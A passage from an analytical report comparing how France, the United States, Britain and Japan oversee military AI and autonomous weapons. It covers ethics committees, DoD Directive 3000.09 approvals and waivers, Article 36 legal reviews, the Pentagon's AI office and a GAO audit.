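The opinion's rules affect systems that engineers might well want to build, such as a swarm whose members reassign tasks among themselves. However, its recommendation on learning leaves the hardest part to the ministry, and it recommends emergency shutdown mechanisms only where appropriate.

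### What the ministry took up

The ministry welcomed the opinion but committed to little. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the minister would comment once her departments had absorbed the conclusions, and that the conclusions confirmed positions France had held for several years. France had already told a UN arms-control meeting in Geneva in August 2019 that the term SALA should mean systems able to define or alter their own mission without human approval. The committee noted that the official definitions were similar.

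Two changes are still visible. First, the government had declared that it would not use a SALA, and the committee wanted it to refuse to manufacture or export them too. In a statement quoted by ActuIA, the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. It described them as systems able to change their rules on lethal force beyond the framework initially set, which is nearly the committee's wording. Second, the committee gave officials a name and a set of conditions for the weapons that France does want.

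It is harder to tell whether the ministry followed the recommendations. In 2021 the committee asked the ministry to define methods of legal review suited to weapons with autonomous functions. In its later opinion on AI, the committee asked the ministry to *apply* suitable methods, in line with ministerial procedures, so the ministry may have defined some in between. The committee asked for a formal chain of responsibility in both opinions, so the ministry had probably not settled that matter in the meantime, although the second request covers a wider range of systems. On the doctrine of the armed forces, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the committee clarified a policy ministers had already chosen and took it slightly further on manufacture and exports.

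### The opinion on AI

The Comité d'éthique de la défense returned to the subject in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), which Pêcheur dates to January of that year. The minister had again asked for the opinion. By the time the committee reported, the ministry had adopted a strategy to speed up the use of AI and created an AI agency to carry it out.

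This opinion covers much more than weapons. In 2021 the committee set aside software that helps people decide, such as a program that ranks possible targets. Now it lists targeting among eleven areas of use, along with intelligence, planning, maintenance and translation. One of its examples is DeMAIA, which analyses images from six cameras on an armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away.

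The opinion contains nine principles and twelve recommendations. The committee recommends that the ministry test each system for defined uses and repeat the checks as the system or its use changes. Training data should be under the ministry's control and, as far as possible, match the military purpose. Lawyers should review a system from start to finish, especially if it identifies targets or opens fire. Soldiers should learn to notice when a system is working badly or has received corrupted data, and they should keep the skills to fight without it. The responsibilities of everyone involved, from the workers who label the data to the commanders who decide, should be clear.

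The committee takes a flexible view of human control. It says that people must decide whether to accept a risk, but it ties the degree of automation to the circumstances and lets commanders vary it. It expects forces to automate some tasks in a mass attack, and wants tools reliable enough to propose "reflex solutions" to an overloaded commander. It also insists that a soldier may doubt the machine and decide differently, and should check the result when possible. These positions are sensible, but the committee sets no minimum time or standard of checking for each target. It says that how much control is enough is a complex question, and recommends ergonomic studies in realistic conditions. The opinion allows an operator with half a minute per target to doubt the machine, but gives no guidance for cases where there is no time to do so.

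The committee is firmer about outside rules. It endorses the exclusion of military systems from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It complains that the Act is 257 pages long, and fears that European research will fall behind and leave French forces dependent on "other people's AI". It also warns that civilian rules could end up applying to the ministry's personnel, finance and logistics software and slow operations. The worry about dependence is reasonable, but the committee is making a case for military and industrial strength, which the ministry could be expected to make anyway.

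### The hearing in parliament

Pêcheur appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee on 17 December 2025, in a public session on the special legal status of soldiers. Most of the questions were about sexual violence in the forces, because Pêcheur also chairs the body that monitors the ministry's programme against it. According to the Assemblée nationale, he said that Parly had created the ethics committee to explain new ethical problems, propose options to the authorities and inform the public, so that the forces could keep both their superiority and their values. He said that it was not created to punish faults or to fill gaps in the legal and ethical control of the forces, and that its next opinion would deal with high-intensity warfare.

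Only one deputy asked about AI. José Gonzalez, of the far-right Rassemblement national, described a soldier whose software identifies threats faster than the soldier can think. He asked whether the committee had found "cognitive red lines" beyond which a human no longer controls the decision. Pêcheur replied that human responsibility remained central, but that the pace of operations would not always allow a simple "red button". He said control meant strict subordination to the commander's assessment and a duty to report. A soldier who gave or obeyed an order contrary to international law could face disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

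Pêcheur named no red line. He held the commander responsible but did not say how much the commander must understand to deserve that responsibility. No deputy asked what the ministry had done with the committee's opinions, and Pêcheur could not have answered for the ministry in any case, so the hearing did not make the ministry explain itself.

### Independence

The committee's clearest advantage over the British panel is that its president comes from outside the ministry, whereas a senior ministry official chairs the British panel. While discussing his work on sexual violence, Pêcheur told the deputies that he had twice resigned from senior government posts because he disagreed with policy, and would do so again. That record is also relevant to his role on the committee. Still, the minister appoints every member, and because members may serve only two terms, only those in their first can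 hope for reappointment. In 2023 seven of the original eighteen left and the minister replaced them. The other eleven, including Pêcheur and Thorette, should have reached the end of their second terms around March 2026, which would let one minister choose most of the committee at once.

Members' access to classified information is also an advantage, and those who work in the ministry will know what to ask for. But nobody is obliged under the order to hand over a document. Because operations are excluded, the committee cannot examine the evidence that would matter most, which is how soldiers use these systems under pressure and how often the systems are wrong. It can hear about new equipment and visit units, as it did for the opinion on AI, and it can recommend that the ministry collect reports on errors, but it cannot investigate an error itself.

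The committee has no power to stop a project, so project teams never have to wait for its agreement. All seven of its opinions are on general subjects, such as soldiers with enhanced physical or mental abilities and the military use of space, and none is a verdict on a particular weapon.

The minister could have kept any of the committee's opinions secret, but all have been published. They are also available in translation, which helps French diplomats explain their position abroad. The committee releases no minutes, and the opinion on AI records neither votes nor dissent. In Britain, the public can read summaries of the panel's discussions but no formal opinions. The French opinions give parliament and the press a definite text they can use to hold the ministry to account, while the British summaries at least show that members disagreed.

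The minister can ignore the ethics committee's opinions without consequence. The order sets no deadline for a reply, and a later minister could amend or abolish the committee by signing another order. The committee on soldiers' conditions, which Pêcheur used to chair, has a firmer legal basis because it rests on a 2005 law. He told the deputies that it informs parliament and the public as well as the government, whereas the ethics committee addresses its opinions to the minister.

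## Approval of autonomous weapons before development and fielding

Four senior officials in the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, can stop a weapon, a power that the British panel and the French committee lack. Three of the four must usually approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. Each can refuse. This power comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the department first issued in November 2012 and replaced with a new version on 25 January 2023.

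### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that use force with some autonomy, whether or not the force is lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by laser or wire, and any system that is not a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, said other policies already governed cyber weapons and the department saw no need to add them.

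The need for senior approval depends mainly on who chooses the target. A weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. An operator who sends a missile against the five tanks on a certain bridge has chosen a specific group, but one who sends it to find any tank of a particular model has left the choice to the weapon.

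Autonomous weapons need the senior review unless the department intends to use them in certain ways. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions
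- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling equipment electronically

The exemption for defending bases and crewed platforms makes sense for a ship's gun that must shoot down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is more open to argument because it depends on how the department intends a weapon to be used rather than on what its software can do. A missile whose software can choose among targets needs no senior approval if its users are supposed to choose the target. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but this rule relies on someone in the chain of command noticing a violation.

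The armed service or agency developing a weapon submits it for review, so it is also the first to judge whether a review is necessary. The department's acquisition rules are supposed to make the service or agency document an exemption before development and again before fielding. The service or agency can ask a working group of officials for advice but does not have to. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who determines whether a weapon needs the review.

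### What the officials must check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a fixed point in the acquisition process. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Research and early prototyping come earlier, so a good deal of money may already have been spent on a weapon before senior officials can refuse it.

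At this point the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask an operator for more input
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and makes failures and tampering less likely and less harmful
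- the developers have plans for realistic testing and for following the department's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials need evidence instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to confuse it. The developers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials also check the training, the operator's controls, the final legal review, and the arrangements for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Fielding means any operational use, so a service can't avoid this step by calling a weapon a prototype, though it can use the weapon in exercises and experiments without this approval.

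This list is demanding and much more specific than anything the British or French ethics bodies can require, but its central phrase is vague. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to launch the weapon but does not have to control it by hand, and it may operate alone after launch. The directive also sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and leaves the levels to the reviewers.

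The reviewers all belong to the department whose weapons they review, as do the officials in the working group that supports them. Those officials come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and testing, and from the Joint Staff. Every member must be a government employee or a serving member of the forces. The testing director's representative is probably the most independent member, since the director's office exists to find out whether weapons work.

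Because the process is secret, outsiders can't tell how strict it is. Human Rights Watch wrote in February 2023 that no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review, more than ten years after the department created it. An official told campaigners he could not comment on individual systems. The reviewers may have approved nothing, or approved several weapons in secret, or the services may have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the new version, with its flowchart and working group, had made a vague process clear enough for developers to follow, without adding major new limits.

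### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The testing rules and the services' duty to conduct legal reviews are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

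Congress has added reporting duties in three successive annual defence laws:

- The law for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and to explain it.
- The law for 2025 requires a yearly report to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
- The law for 2026 requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days.

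Section 1061 of the 2026 law, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the notice to describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report. It applies to any successor to the directive, so the department can't avoid the requirements by issuing a new one. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) see the section as the latest of several attempts by Congress to find out how the department applies the directive.

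These laws give Congress information but no power to approve or refuse a weapon. A waived weapon may have been in use for a month before the committees hear of it. The reporting duties cover only approvals, deployments, waivers and changes to the rules. A service that decides its weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt must record its decision, but none of the three laws specifically requires it to send that record to Congress. A programme manager in a hurry would therefore find an exemption much more attractive than a waiver.

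The directive is also only a departmental order, so the secretary of defense can currently change its conditions as long as he reports the change afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists writing the directive's requirements into law among Congress's options, along with restricting funding for autonomous weapons.

### The update due in 2026

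The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered annual reviews of the directive and gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it. If it did issue an update, the defence committees should have received an explanation within 30 days. Until a new text is published, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

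The department is also reorganising how it buys these weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The project team preparing it will also prototype a new acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

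The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review, but it does not list the planned new command, which would have powers to buy its own weapons. The department could add the command in an update, or leave the duty with whichever service runs the purchase. It would be a poor result if the command's duty to seek approval were unclear, since it has the strongest reason to move quickly.

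### Legal reviews under Article 36

A weapons review is narrower than the senior review, which is a policy decision on whether the department wants and trusts a weapon. When the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 requires them to consider whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

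The treaty does not specify who should carry out the review. In Britain, military lawyers from the three services do it at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank. In the United States, the military departments are responsible, in coordination with the Defense Department's general counsel. Reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They can answer these questions for a rifle mostly from its design and ammunition. For a munition with a neural network, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target depends on how often the network mistakes, for example, a tractor for a tank, and in what conditions, so lawyers need that information from test engineers.

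Few states publish the results of their weapons reviews. Britain has published a description of its procedure but not the reviews of individual weapons. Article 36 does not require publication, and it created no body to which states must report. Many parties do not seem to have a regular procedure, so they have little to publish. A useful review would also reveal what a weapon can do and where it fails, which would help an enemy, and manufacturers have secrets to protect. Governments tend to treat legal advice as confidential anyway, since a published doubt could be cited in court. These concerns are understandable reasons to withhold a whole review, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of reviews in a year or how many ended in a refusal or in conditions on use.

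The treaty was written for weapons that stay much the same after approval, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons using modern AI do not. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Further tuning for one theatre may make a model worse in others, including those in its original training data. Performance can also drift after deployment in ways that operators cannot detect. The article is a position paper and some of the failures it describes are hypothetical, but poor performance outside the training data is among the best documented weaknesses of neural networks.

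Software also changes faster than lawyers can review it. If a supplier releases a new version every three weeks and a review takes three months, four more versions will be out before the first review ends. Lawyers cannot review every version at that rate, but they could approve a set of limits, such as certain kinds of target in certain terrain with a tested error rate, and review a new version only if it goes beyond them.

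In outline, the American directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. It is unclear whether retraining a network without changing its structure makes its algorithm substantially different. Any change after initial operational testing must also go through suitable tests, and changes to the system's "operating states" may require a complete retest. The retest rule suits software that moves between defined states such as searching, tracking and attacking. After retraining, a munition might pass through the same states in the same order but identify tanks differently. The testing director can still order tests in such a case, but the list of states would not show the change.

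Recent Pentagon policy is moving toward fewer repeat checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. The memo says lawyers should complete a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Speed is easier to defend for these weapons than for almost any others, because delays in fielding them also lead to deaths and their targets are mostly machines. But if a system learns, someone has to examine it to know whether a change is material.

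Governments have also made political commitments that are not legally binding. The US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later. The declaration's measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials of the most consequential uses, and testing throughout a system's life. It has no inspectors or reporting duty, so an endorsing state that takes none of these measures risks only embarrassment if others find out.

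### Approval by level of risk in Britain and Japan

Britain has no special approval procedure for autonomous weapons. JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, from payroll to targeting. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their system and update the assessment as the system changes. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The part of defence running a project can approve modest risks, while the gravest go to the ministry's centre and ultimately to ministers. The senior officer responsible for AI in each part of defence oversees the process.

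For weapons, the ministry's June 2022 policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American phrase. The legal review remains a separate process.

A risk scale has a clear advantage over the American trigger because it also covers software that only recommends targets. But the rating is a judgement of degree, made first by the team that wants the project to go ahead. A British developer's claim that a risk is moderate is easier to make in good faith, and harder for anyone else to disprove, than an American developer's claim that a weapon meets a fairly precise definition of semi-autonomous.

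Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on defence equipment that uses AI. Officials classify the equipment as high or low risk according to how much the AI affects its destructive functions. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy check, which is meant to exclude lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, and then a technical check on matters such as reliability and whether operators can understand the system. This review starts at the research stage, earlier than the American one, which comes at formal development.

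The ministry then revised its broader AI policy on 27 November 2026. *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*, a Kyodo news agency report in The Straits Times, describes five principles in the new Defence AI Vision, including keeping human judgement in decisions and not accepting AI recommendations blindly. The previous policy's wording, "human involvement must be ensured", became "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". Kyodo presents this as stronger language, but it may be weaker in one respect, because a commander can bear responsibility for an attack in which nobody was involved at the time. The principle on human judgement fills part of that gap. However, the vision is a statement of policy, and project teams must still satisfy the 2025 guidelines.

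### One munition, two procedures

Suppose an army wants a small loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. A camera and a neural network mark armoured vehicles on the operator's screen. In version 1, the operator taps a vehicle and the munition dives at it. The enemy then starts jamming the radio link, so version 2 can attack on its own when it loses contact, hitting any vehicle of four listed models inside a five-kilometre square. Version 3 is version 2 with a network retrained on desert footage.

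In the United States, version 1 counts as semi-autonomous. The directive allows such weapons to find, rank and suggest targets, provided that the operator makes the decision. The army documents the exemption, tests the munition, obtains a legal review and fields it without an under secretary's approval. Yet the network determines which vehicles the operator sees. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any system that needs AI to function, brings AI-specific risks and contributes to decisions on lethal force, whether or not a human is in charge. Version 1 would meet these criteria.

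Version 2 chooses its own targets, and none of the defensive exemptions applies because it goes out to search for them. The army must obtain three approvals before formal development and three more before fielding. If soldiers are already dying because of the jamming, one of the officials may request a waiver, and Congress must be notified within 30 days after the waiver is issued. The army may then treat version 3 as a routine update covered by the approval of version 2. A move from forest to desert ought to require a new review, because the directive lists the operational environment among the changes that matter. The army's own staff would be the first to decide whether the difference was substantial.

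In Britain, version 1 would need an ethical risk assessment as well as a legal review, and a weapon that marks targets should score high enough on the assessment to go to senior officials. Version 2 would probably go to ministers, who would have to decide whether drawing a square on a map counts as context-appropriate human involvement. Version 3 would need an updated assessment, and its approval would depend on whether the project team thought the risk had increased.

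| Version | Who approves in the United States | Who approves in Britain | Who outside the ministry must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator taps the target | The army, under an exemption | Officials, at a level set by the risk | Nobody in either country |
| 2: attacks alone when jammed | Three senior officials, twice | Probably ministers | US defence committees, in the yearly report; nobody in Britain |
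| 2, under an urgent waiver | The deputy secretary of defense | No equivalent waiver; urgent purchases use a faster route | US defence committees, within 30 days; nobody in Britain |
| 3: retrained for the desert | The army, unless it finds a substantial difference | Depends on the new risk score | Nobody in either country, unless the US army asks for a new review |

Versions 1 and 3 could therefore reach soldiers in either country without anyone outside the ministry having to know. The British procedure allows this for every version, because no rule requires the ministry to tell parliament about an individual approval. Members of parliament can ask, but they would need to know what to ask about.

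The munition's supplier is in a sense an outsider and would know about each version, but it could lose its contract if it raised concerns. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The department was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, but the dispute may still discourage other suppliers from raising concerns.

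### Software outside the weapon

Some of the most influential military AI is not part of a weapon. For example, a program that ranks targets for a headquarters may fall outside Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon is likely to buy it through its Software Acquisition Pathway, which is designed to deliver software in small, frequent releases.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well that route works for AI. They followed two hypothetical projects, one with AI and one with ordinary software, through the documents and decisions required in the planning phase. At each step they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI project needs. The rules covered general cybersecurity and modular software development well, but gave little or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's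 origins, deciding when to retrain it, or responding when its performance drifts.

The rules on human oversight are in supplementary documents, not in the papers that every project must produce. A team has to write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support, but it does not have to write a plan for human oversight or pass a responsible-AI gate before moving on. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own inconsistent interpretations, and they recommend a special branch of the route for AI. They examined what the rules require of an imaginary project. A conscientious office may well do more than the rules require, but one under pressure to deliver can leave out any document that is not mandatory.

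In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. The newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the revised document and described a new chapter on the future of targeting in a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions. The chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

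The document also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames.

The Pentagon replied to the report that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well describe current practice accurately, but the directive does not guarantee it. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the requirement for human judgement does not mean that a human is in the loop. The reply also does not specify which decisions are critical. If the critical decision is the launch, version 2 of the imaginary munition also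 has a human in the loop, because a soldier drew the square before the radio link failed. The directive has long exempted defensive weapons that pick out incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, so the claim that AI does not select targets can be true only if the Pentagon does not count those weapons as AI.

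## Offices and councils that supervise AI inside defence ministries

Most military AI is not a weapon, so it never reaches the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. In the Pentagon, the project team and its armed service or agency are mainly responsible for deciding whether, for example, a program that sorts drone footage has been tested enough, and for noticing if it gets worse. They work under guidance from a central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

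### From principles to a work plan

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee. The department's leaders asked it for principles covering both combat and other uses. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published in 2019, describes a 15-month study with two public listening sessions, three expert round tables and almost 200 pages of public comments. The board consulted more than 100 experts and tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise.

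The US Defense Innovation Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate levels of judgement and answer for the results. The directive on autonomous weapons also uses the vague word "appropriate". "Equitable" means avoiding unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The principle is limited to unintended bias presumably because a targeting system is supposed to treat soldiers and civilians differently. A traceable system has methods and data that staff can inspect, a reliable one passes tests for a defined use, and a governable one can be switched off by its operators if it behaves in unintended ways. The board could only make recommendations, but the secretary of defense adopted all five principles in February 2020, with some changes of wording.

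Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, followed in May 2021 with a memo on how to apply them. It contains six tenets:

- governance: each service and agency, and the department as a whole, should have structures and procedures for oversight
- warfighter trust: training, testing and real-time monitoring should show soldiers how far to rely on a system
- product and acquisition life cycle: tools and guidance should cover a system from design to retirement
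- requirements validation: the official requirements for a system should include responsible AI
- ecosystem: the department should work with allies, universities and industry
- workforce: the department should recruit and train people who can do all this

In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigns 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", to particular offices. According to CDAO officials, one of the first tasks the department completed was having each service and agency name a responsible AI lead.

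The plan still leaves many decisions to project teams. Under the reliability principle, for example, a program that marks vehicles in drone footage needs a defined use, such as daytime footage over open country, and tests that match that use. Under the trust tenet, somebody should monitor the program once soldiers have it. The team must still decide how many missed vehicles per hundred should trigger retraining, who receives the alert, and whether the supplier has to hand over its test data. A team can endorse all the principles and tenets without mentioning monitoring in its contract.

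The tenets also lack the force of an order. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which carries the NPR story, also reports her saying that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. How long they hold that view probably depends on what their superiors seem to care about.

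### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Pentagon has reorganised its AI management several times. In 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. A December 2021 memo replaced the centre with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary at the time, wanted an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

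The most senior forum is the CDAO Governing Council, which is chaired by the CDAO's head and made up of officials of four-star rank. In 2022 it replaced a steering group of officials one rank lower. The offices that merged into the CDAO brought more than 20 working groups and forums with them. Margaret Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy head, told FedScoop that the council was meant to bring these groups together and gather views before an issue went to the deputy secretary. Greg Allen, a former strategy director at the old centre, welcomed the higher rank but asked which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on. Palmieri did not confirm that this had been settled, but said the office was ready to take whatever decisions the deputy secretary delegated.

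The Responsible AI Division, a small staff inside the CDAO, does the daily work. In the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials described its job as speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and removing policy barriers. The division organises the Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from the services and agencies compare methods and solve problems. Two other CDAO branches work on AI policy and collect lessons from projects.

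The services and agencies do the rest, and must find their own staff and money for their share of the 64 tasks. CDAO officials call this a federated approach. It suits a department in which the Navy and a mapping agency need very different tests. The centre can issue guidance but has little power to enforce it, so the approach depends a good deal on continued communication between the centre and the services.

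The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that two of the CDAO's key founding documents were still drafts in June 2024, about two and a half years after a memo created the office. As a result, the rest of the department lacked a clear definition of the CDAO's responsibilities. The GAO now cites a chartering directive for the CDAO, so at least part of that gap seems to have closed.

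On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to unify AI strategy with development, bring research closer to operations and speed up delivery. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the old AI centre, said the forces would take such a move to mean that AI is not a priority. But Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move much more quickly.

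Both men were talking about how well the Pentagon would deliver AI, but the move also affects supervision. The research under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and the working group that supports those reviews includes people from both the research office and the AI office. Since the move, both offices answer to that under secretary, so AI staff who doubt a weapon that the research side favours have to take it up with their own boss.

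### What the GAO found

The GAO published its review on 14 October 2026, after a Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defence bill called for it. The auditors questioned CDAO officials and surveyed ten parts of the department. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the report, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for defence intelligence, geospatial intelligence and threat reduction. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition.

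A 2023 memo gave the CDAO ten posts for responsible AI, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter that defines its members' duties or how often they should meet. Officials from four components told the GAO that during the gap, they had difficulties the council might have eased. According to Bot Mutiny, the Joint Staff struggled to coordinate tasks from the plan, and the Air Force had trouble learning from others while it built its own governance structure.

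At project level the picture is more mixed, as EconoTimes and KJZZ report:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component at least begun to set up an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 yes |
| Has it at least begun to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Do the selected project's requirements reflect the tenets? | 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the project's outputs in use? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
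| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |

At least two components were therefore setting up a body without having taken steps to decide what it would do. The six offices that found risks had at least looked for them, whereas the four that found none may have had harmless projects or may not have looked hard. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are arguably more troubling than a "no", because a project team that had discussed the question would know the answer. However, Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage.

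The GAO acknowledges that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot show how common any of this is. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, closing on the day Feinberg moved the CDAO and about five months before the department adopted a strategy that put speed first. The answers therefore mostly describe the earlier, more cautious Pentagon, when the working council was dormant or only just meeting again.

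More staff at the centre would not solve every problem. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it could not get enough information about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. Fixing these problems requires engineering work to make the tools available on classified systems and different contracts with suppliers.

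The GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the working council and address the division's shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. A charter is short and would cost almost nothing. The staffing recommendation is harder to carry out because CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring. The department could also decide that the division needs fewer people and argue that this addresses the recommendation.

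The US Department of Defense's record on older recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggests that it finds it easier to produce documents than to organise its AI work. The GAO closed a 2022 recommendation on AI strategy after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023. But the department only partly agreed with a 2023 recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. It said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent the GAO nothing further. The GAO now suggests that Congress order the department to act on this recommendation and on an earlier request to define responsibilities for AI.

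### Does supervision slow adoption?

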